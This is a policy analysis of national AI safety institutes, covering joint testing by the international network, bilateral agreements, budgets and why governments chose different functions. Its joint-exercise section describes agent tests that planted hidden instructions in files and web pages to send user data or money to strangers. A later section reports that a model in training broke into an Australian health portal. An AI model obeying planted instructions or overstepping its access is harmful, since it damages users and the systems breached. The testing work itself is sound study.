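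The Network's members run tests together and agree on what counts as good practice. No published agreement lets the Network demand a model from a developer or oblige a member to follow its guidance. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), around 400 scientists called in October 2026 for a stronger international body that would set rules for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious incidents. The Network does neither. National interests also affect its discussions, and the American centre, then called CAISI, said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

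### A joint test of AI agents

The Network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, shows how members can divide up a test. Its main aim was to learn how to test AI agents, so the participants did not name the models. They split the work into two parts, as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes:

| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Cyber-attacks |
|---|---|---|
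| Leader | Singapore | Britain |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 capture-the-flag and coding tasks |
| Models tested | One closed, one open-weight | Two open-weight |
| Contributions from others | Translation, marking, extra tasks and variations of the test | Analysis by Canada, Kenya and South Korea |

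The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In some, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Other tasks contained risks the user had overlooked, such as a password in a set of posts to publish. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone.

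Singapore ran the tests with its Moonshot software. Two other language models and people who knew each language marked the results separately. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026) report that the closed model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the open-weight model in about 23%. The automatic markers disagreed with the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marker and the language. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and both automatic markers classified the request as harmless.

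The pass rates are hard to interpret because they combine safety with skill. An agent failed if it misused a tool and so didn't complete a harmless task, even though it had done nothing dangerous. An agent too weak to follow a hidden malicious instruction could pass. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi results, found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, including when it came with a hidden attack. The team suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they grew more capable. Governments that treat a low score for harmful behaviour as evidence of good safeguards may therefore be mistaken.

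#### Differences between the teams

Translators and markers made different choices. For Hindi, the Singaporean team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with an Indian one in some places. The Canadian team kept passwords and file names in English but rewrote people's names in Farsi script. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool failed. Markers disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some were also quicker than others to declare a task impossible to judge.

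A gap between two languages may therefore reflect the translation, the marking or chance. The closed model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. With 156 tasks and one run of each, both figures have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a ten-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Comparing each task with its own translation might be more precise.

Some differences between the institutes' tests were deliberate. France tried another model and a simpler prompt for the automatic markers. The original prompt had asked them to classify each task's type, which the organisers already knew. South Korea varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choices are, and found no significant effect on the closed model's safety.

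In the cyber tests, the three teams ran the same baseline and then each changed different settings. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. Removing the tool for running Python programs had little effect because the agents found other ways to run them. A higher temperature reduced the success of one model, which Seah and colleagues call Model E in their detailed results and Model F in their summary. Their graphs and figures support Model E.

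Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The British institute's later cyber tests showed that this result did not hold for newer models. The participants advised trying several limits on a comparable model before choosing one for the main test, and that advice has held up better.

The teams also found faults in the tests they had borrowed. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused 4 of one agent's 10 attempts to fail. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of a broken test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Better agents might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. Any institute that reused the benchmark without reading the transcripts could have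 repeated the error.

### What the members have agreed since

The San Diego discussions led to a list of eight agreed practices in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide on the purpose of a test before running it;
- publish enough about the method for others to repeat it;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best or its typical performance;
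- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand;
- estimate the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these. The members could not agree on whether every test needs a risk model, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test whole AI systems as well as models.

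The Network had papers on three of those five questions by the time it met in Seoul in July 2026. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, which suits its experience with chatbots and other applications. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or train it on the test. France advised evaluators to work out which decision a test could change, then start with a version that needs few resources. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the papers alongside the Network's first full guide.

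The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It combines work from institutes with different core functions, drawing on NIST's draft AI 800-2, the British elicitation method and Singapore's Starter Kit. It recommends both Inspect and Moonshot. Australia republished the guide for its own evaluators the day after the British institute announced it.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends trying out prompts on two to five questions, using 70–80% of the questions to improve the settings, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. This keeps tuning separate from scoring, as the British institute already does, but it leaves few questions for the final score when a benchmark is small. With 100 questions, about 25 would remain, and a score of 70% on them would have a margin of about 18 points either way as an estimate of performance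 on similar questions. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

The guide does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results, and it leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies and most problems specific to agents. A country could use it to set up a basic testing team, but would need other help to repeat the British cyber tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

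### The agreements with Australia and Germany

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many governments wanted to learn from Britain's institute after it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

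Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May, while Australia was still setting up its institute. They agreed to share information on what new models can do and how to test them, and to conduct joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the deal will also "open the door" to staff exchanges, but gives no numbers or dates. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention exchanges.

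Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain and Germany promised to share testing practice, including on cyber-security, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. Their *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce) notes that the EU's AI Office has its own powers under European law.

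The British-American agreement of April 2024 provided for model access and staff transfers. Neither the Australian summary nor the German statement provides for model access. Britain cannot promise Australia or Germany access to closed models without the developers' consent, because developers give Britain that access voluntarily. The two newer agreements are mainly a way to learn how to test, and perhaps to hear about a finding early.

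### What can and cannot be shared

Software is the easiest thing to share. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but the teams running the cyber tests used a version of one benchmark that the American centre had published. They needed no American staff or permission. Methods and published findings are almost as easy to share, although a partner still needs people who can judge whether they apply to its own hospitals, languages or power companies.

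Datasets are harder to share because a model may learn the answers if the questions become public. Institutes can exchange private questions, but each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Detailed biological or cyber tests could also help an attacker. A government may therefore share a score but not the test behind it, and its partner has to take the score largely on trust.

Unreleased models are much harder to share, since a developer can give only one government access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from Britain, despite a British-American agreement to share access. Joint tests are easier once a model is available to customers, as Kimi K3 was.

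Governments can exchange classified results if they trust each other to keep them secret. But a minister who receives a classified warning may not be able to pass it on to a hospital or an electricity company, and independent researchers cannot check it.

An institute that lends experienced staff to another has fewer people to run its own tests. Britain's institute has little more than 100 technical employees, so sending five abroad would take away nearly 5% of them. The visiting experts could train others, but if the host had not hired anyone to learn from them, it would lose their help when they went home.

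### How dependent specialisation makes a country

A country can borrow most of what it needs for standards work. If Britain left the Network, Japan could keep using Inspect and the published guides, though it would have to maintain or replace the software as models changed. A country without its own research grants can use results published elsewhere or join a shared fund, as Canada did with the Alignment Project, but it has less say over the research topics.

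Testing is different because the most valuable result may concern a model that is not yet public. A country without testers depends on its partner to look for the right danger, find it and pass on the warning in time. The American centre halted its public assessments, which shows how quickly a partner can stop publishing.

Building a large testing team would not remove all of this dependence, as Britain's difficulties with access show. Much of it exists because companies in another country own the leading closed models, so it would remain whichever function Canada chose.

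A country that specialises gives up the ability to check a partner's claims or investigate questions the partner has no reason to study, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu. A small technical team, such as Canada could now afford, could do some of this work with open-weight models and shared software. The team could not replace early access to models, but it would be ready to test one if a developer offered it.

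## Why governments chose different functions

Ministers who announce a safety institute describe what it will do but seldom say why they chose that work over something else, so outsiders have to infer many of the reasons. Four plausible explanations are the money available, whether the country had companies building frontier models, which agencies already existed, and what ministers hoped to gain.

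### Nine countries compared

The budgets below are in US dollars, converted at US$1.30 to the pound, C$1.39 to the US dollar and an assumed US$0.70 to the Australian dollar.

| Country | Yearly budget | Host | Domestic developers | Core function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $86 million (2026) | Science department, then Cabinet Office from July 2026 | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Testing |
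| United States | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | NIST | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Testing |
| Canada | $7 million (average, 2024–29), before new money in 2026 | Industry department, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | Cohere, behind the frontier | Funding research |
| Singapore | Not comparable: $37 million start-up grant (2022) | Digital Trust Centre; IMDA for assurance | None at the frontier | Methods, tools and assurance |
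| Japan | Not disclosed (2024) | IPA | None at the frontier | Methods and standards |
| South Korea | No figure | ETRI | Naver, LG and others, behind the frontier | Methods (provisional) |
| India | No separate figure | IndiaAI Mission | Small developers, behind the frontier | Research by partners |
| France | Unclear (2024) | Inria and LNE (2024 centre) | Mistral AI, behind the frontier | Methods (provisional) |
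| Australia | $7 million (2026–27) | Industry department | None at the frontier | Testing (provisional) |

Only four countries have yearly figures that allow any comparison, and these figures do not all cover the same things. The entries marked provisional are based more on plans and tasks set by law than on work done.

### Budgets

Governments with small budgets evidently do not have to choose grants. The American, Canadian and Australian budgets are each between $7 million and $10 million a year, but the American centre tests models, the Canadian institute mostly funds professors and the Australian one is building a testing team.

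Money limits how much testing a government can do. At the British institute's total budget per technical employee, Australia's $7 million would pay for eight or nine technical staff. But Britain had the money before it settled on testing. Ministers gave the first taskforce £100 million seven months before they announced the institute, and they could have spent it on university grants or computers instead.

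India also had money to spend. The government gave its IndiaAI Mission about 10,372 crore rupees (more than US$1 billion) over five years, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* (2026). Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) shows 44% of that going to computing capacity. Even a small share of the total would have paid for a testing team larger than Australia's, so the lack of one reflects the government's priorities.

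*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues that Britain's institute gets early access to models because it receives 16 times as much money as Australia's. The order of events only partly supports this. Developers promised Britain access in June 2023, when the responsible department had one AI researcher, so they were not rewarding it for good tests. The quality of the work may have mattered more later, as some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

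### Frontier companies

A government with frontier developers on its territory has an obvious reason to test their models and can more easily bring their executives to a meeting. The United States, which has most of the world's leading developers, fits this explanation except in its budget. Its centre gets about a ninth of the funding that Britain's does.

The American budget may be small for two reasons. The government can also use other technical agencies, such as the NSA, so the centre's budget understates what the government can spend on testing. The government also wants American companies to beat foreign competitors, and has told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of their technology. Having domestic companies may therefore make a government less eager for a powerful testing body. But if having them can lead to either more or less testing, their presence alone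 is a poor predictor of how much testing a government will do.

The prime minister was personally involved and was about to host the first AI safety summit, which probably helped Britain secure developers' promises of access in 2023 at least as much as having Google DeepMind in London did. Two of the three developers that made those promises, OpenAI and Anthropic, were American.

France and South Korea have companies that train their own large models, and neither government built a tester like Britain's. Supporters of the explanation could reasonably reply that these companies are behind the frontier, so their governments had less to test. But that leaves only Britain and the United States as supporting cases. South Korea's ministry may also have less need for a large testing team because Korean law leaves risk assessment to the developers.

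Australia has no frontier developer, but it began testing frontier models in 2026. The Australian AI Safety Institute has in-house specialists and memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. A government can evidently want to test models, and get some cooperation from developers, without having a domestic one.

### Agencies that already existed

Canada gave its grant programme to a charity that already made grants, and Japan put its institute in an agency that already advised companies on computer security. These matches do not prove that the host organisation influenced the choice of function, because a minister who wants to give grants will look for an organisation that already makes them.

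Canada and Singapore had each adopted their style of work before they set up an institute, which is good evidence that existing agencies influenced the choice of function. CIFAR had been running Canada's AI research posts since 2017. Singapore's IMDA released its first AI testing toolkit in May 2022, before ChatGPT and well before any country had a safety institute, and CFG traces the Singaporean approach back to 2019.

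In July 2024 France opened an AI evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. The centre was meant to develop new evaluations, provide infrastructure for them and hold a regular evaluation campaign, work that suits a research institute and a measurement laboratory. INESIA, the national institute France announced in January 2025, brings together these two and other existing state bodies.

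Britain fits this explanation least well. It already had a large research funder, UK Research and Innovation, and a measurement laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory. It could have followed Canada or France, but it built a new organisation instead. The United States did use an existing agency, NIST, but the centre there became mainly a tester, even though NIST is known for standards.

Existing agencies may have influenced Britain in a different way. Digital Watch reports that Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, argued in 2024 that a single body for every AI risk would be "like duplicating government itself". Regulators would handle AI in their own fields, and the institute would study the most advanced models, which no regulator was equipped to do. Avoiding overlap is a sensible aim, and Araujo and colleagues note that critics accused the earliest institutes of duplicating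 standards bodies. But if using an existing agency and working around one both count as its influence, any choice a government makes will fit the explanation, which makes it almost impossible to refute.

#### India's network

India announced its "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the government's IndiaAI Mission would incubate the hub, and universities, research institutes and companies would join it and take on projects. At the same event, ministers offered researchers and companies shared access to more than 18,000 processors. They also invited proposals for Indian foundation models, according to Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

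Reports since then have left it unclear whether the institute exists. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. In July, ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) said it was still being established. In October, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that 13 projects were running but that the institute had yet to be formally constituted. These accounts are compatible if the partners are doing research before the government has set up the central body.

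India's network resembles Canada's system more than Britain's, since outside organisations do the research. India may have chosen this structure partly because its AI mission already spreads its money widely, with 58 centres of excellence and 543 data laboratories approved by July, though this is an inference. Officials' stated aims, which concern AI policy as a whole, are to preserve India's "strategic autonomy" and to ensure that every class in society benefits.

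Under this arrangement, each member of the network pursues its own project, so creating a common set of tests is difficult unless someone at the hub has the staff and authority to coordinate the work. At the same October event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks. India has since set up other bodies for coordination. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) describes a group of ministries formed in April 2026 and a committee of technical and policy experts, but neither is a testing team.

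### What ministers wanted

Britain's stated aim leads fairly directly to testing. Ilott said the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", and a government that does not know what models can do has good reason to examine them. In 2024, OMFIF described Canada's aims as protecting against the risks of advanced AI and strengthening the country's position as a potential leader in the field. Grants to well-known professors serve the second aim well, though Canadian ministers could have pursued it in other ways.

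Akiko Murakami, executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, has spoken of the need to "balance innovation and regulation". The institute's staffing may explain its work as much as that aim does. Many of its members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. Murakami was chief digital officer of an insurance company. They are well placed to write a guide that companies can use, but a foreign developer might be reluctant to give them an unreleased model. It is unknown whether officials considered this when they chose the staff.

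A government's broad aim does little to explain which functions it chose, as Australia and Singapore show. Andrew Charlton, the Australian assistant minister responsible for the institute, argued in July 2026 that a lack of trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI, and that safety would help people adopt the technology. Singapore presents itself as a trusted place to deploy AI for much the same reason. Yet Singapore is building a market of private firms that test applications, while Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that Australia was "building a national testing capability" for frontier models.

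The two aims may differ in ways that are not obvious from the speeches. Singapore wants buyers to trust particular applications, while Australian ministers were also worried about national dependence. The Australian Prime Minister's July 2026 speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, calls for building AI capability at home to strengthen the country's sovereignty.

Governments also have reasons they are unlikely to state publicly. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and the following month dropped plans for ten mandatory "guardrails", which would have required developers to test their systems and submit to outside assessment. Business groups had objected to the guardrails, according to Region (2025), but Information Age reports that the Business Council of Australia had called for a safety institute. Ministers may have seen an institute without regulatory powers as a way to act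 that business would accept. Publicly, the industry minister and Charlton instead cited Australia's promise at the Seoul summit, the need for advice on gaps in regulation, and the speed at which AI was changing (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

### How Australia's institute changed within a year

At first, Australian ministers emphasised advice. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, but gave more space to its role in helping existing regulators and recommending changes to the law. By July 2026 Charlton was insisting that the institute was not a think tank. He said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, and that its team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

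It was also supporting research by others. It was working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when many AI agents interact, including how a malicious instruction could pass from agent to agent. CSIRO, the national science agency, was leading a project on how people can supervise very capable systems, with help from the Australian and British institutes.

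In June, an OpenAI model in training broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not report the breach until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November the government proposed a regulator with powers to penalise frontier developers that failed to report incidents or refused independent evaluation of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the safety institute would carry out the evaluations.

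This sequence is some of the best evidence on causes, because three of the four proposed factors hardly changed that year. The institute stayed in the same department, Australia still had no frontier developer, and the budget had been set at the start. Ministers' wishes did change, and the incident appears to have been the main reason. Canada's minister likewise asked his institute to examine OpenAI only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Explanations based on a country's lasting features will miss the effect of such events.

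Much could still change before the Australian plan becomes law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said which companies and models the rules would cover or when they would start. It is also unclear how the institute would pay for the work. An Australian Government budget paper gives it A$10.5 million in 2026–27 and only A$7.8 million the year after. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* puts the total at A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Ministers agreed these sums before they proposed compulsory evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for the people needed to do the work.

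### Testers write standards, and standards bodies test

Other institutes have moved beyond their first function too. The British and American institutes, which began with testing, also write guidance, and the British institute leads a research fund. The Japanese and Canadian institutes, which began with other functions, plan to do more testing.

A testing team can publish the methods it already uses with little extra work, while a body that starts with guides or grants has to build most of its testing capacity from scratch. That may be why Britain already does all three jobs while Japan and Canada are still at the planning stage.

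Governments' reasons for their choices are harder to identify because some ministers may have picked a convenient first function and expected the institute to grow. A table of institutes by function drawn up in 2024 would have listed Canada under testing and left Australia blank.

### What nine countries can show about causes

Nine cases are enough to disprove a general claim. Australia started testing without a frontier company of its own, so a country does not need one to begin. Nor does a strong grant-maker always lead a government to make grants its institute's main work, since Britain has one and its institute mainly does other things.

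Comparing nine countries cannot show how much each cause matters. Even if each of four causes were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and nine countries could cover at most nine of them. Britain makes the problem worse because it had generous funding, a leading laboratory, a new organisation and ministers interested in security all at once. It is impossible to tell whether it would still have built a testing team if one of these had been missing.

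The nine governments also did not decide independently. Several had promised at Seoul to work together, and later institutes could copy earlier ones or deliberately do something different. Australia has hired former British staff and adopted British methods. If its institute ends up resembling Britain's, the reason could be imitation rather than some other feature the two countries share.

Evidence from inside each government would help more than adding a tenth country to the comparison. A cabinet paper that compared a testing team with a grant programme and gave reasons for rejecting one would be more useful than speeches. Until such papers are public, dated events within one country are the best substitute.

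### Should small countries specialise?

The main argument for specialising is that it avoids duplicating fixed costs. Suppose a testing team costs US$5 million a year in salaries and secure systems before it runs any tests, and each round of tests costs another US$500,000. (These figures are invented.) Three countries with US$7 million each could afford four rounds each, or 12 in total, and many of those would probably cover the same models. If they pooled the money in one team, they could afford 32. Developers would also deal with one government instead of three.

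If countries pooled everything, they would have no money left for grants or guides, so a more realistic arrangement is for one country to test while its partners do other work and exchange the results. Canada would keep using its professors and Singapore its experience with applications. Charlton's account of Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada partly supports this view. He said the agreements would give the new institute shared methods and expertise, and that "middle powers" should tackle such risks together.

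Opponents worry about who would set the agenda. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argues that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. More efficient testing doesn't help a country if nobody else is asking its questions, such as how safe a model's medical advice is in Tamil.

Access to models is another worry. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests, we must invest* points out that Australians lost access to the most advanced models in June 2026 because of a decision made in the United States. It concludes that Australia needs more research, computing and skilled people of its own. The loss of access is a good reason not to rely on one foreign supplier, but a weaker argument for a testing institute, because Australian testers would have lost access too.

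Australia's planned law provides a stronger argument for a government running its own tests. If a regulator fines a developer after an evaluation, the company may challenge the result in court. Officials would then have to defend how the test was done, which they could hardly do with a secret score from another government. A country that intends to penalise companies therefore needs people who can run the tests and defend the results, while one that only wants early warnings can rely more on a partner.

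That still leaves room to specialise. On its present budget, Australia may have little choice but to use software from Britain, take part in joint tests and keep its own staff for the models and harms its regulator cares about most.
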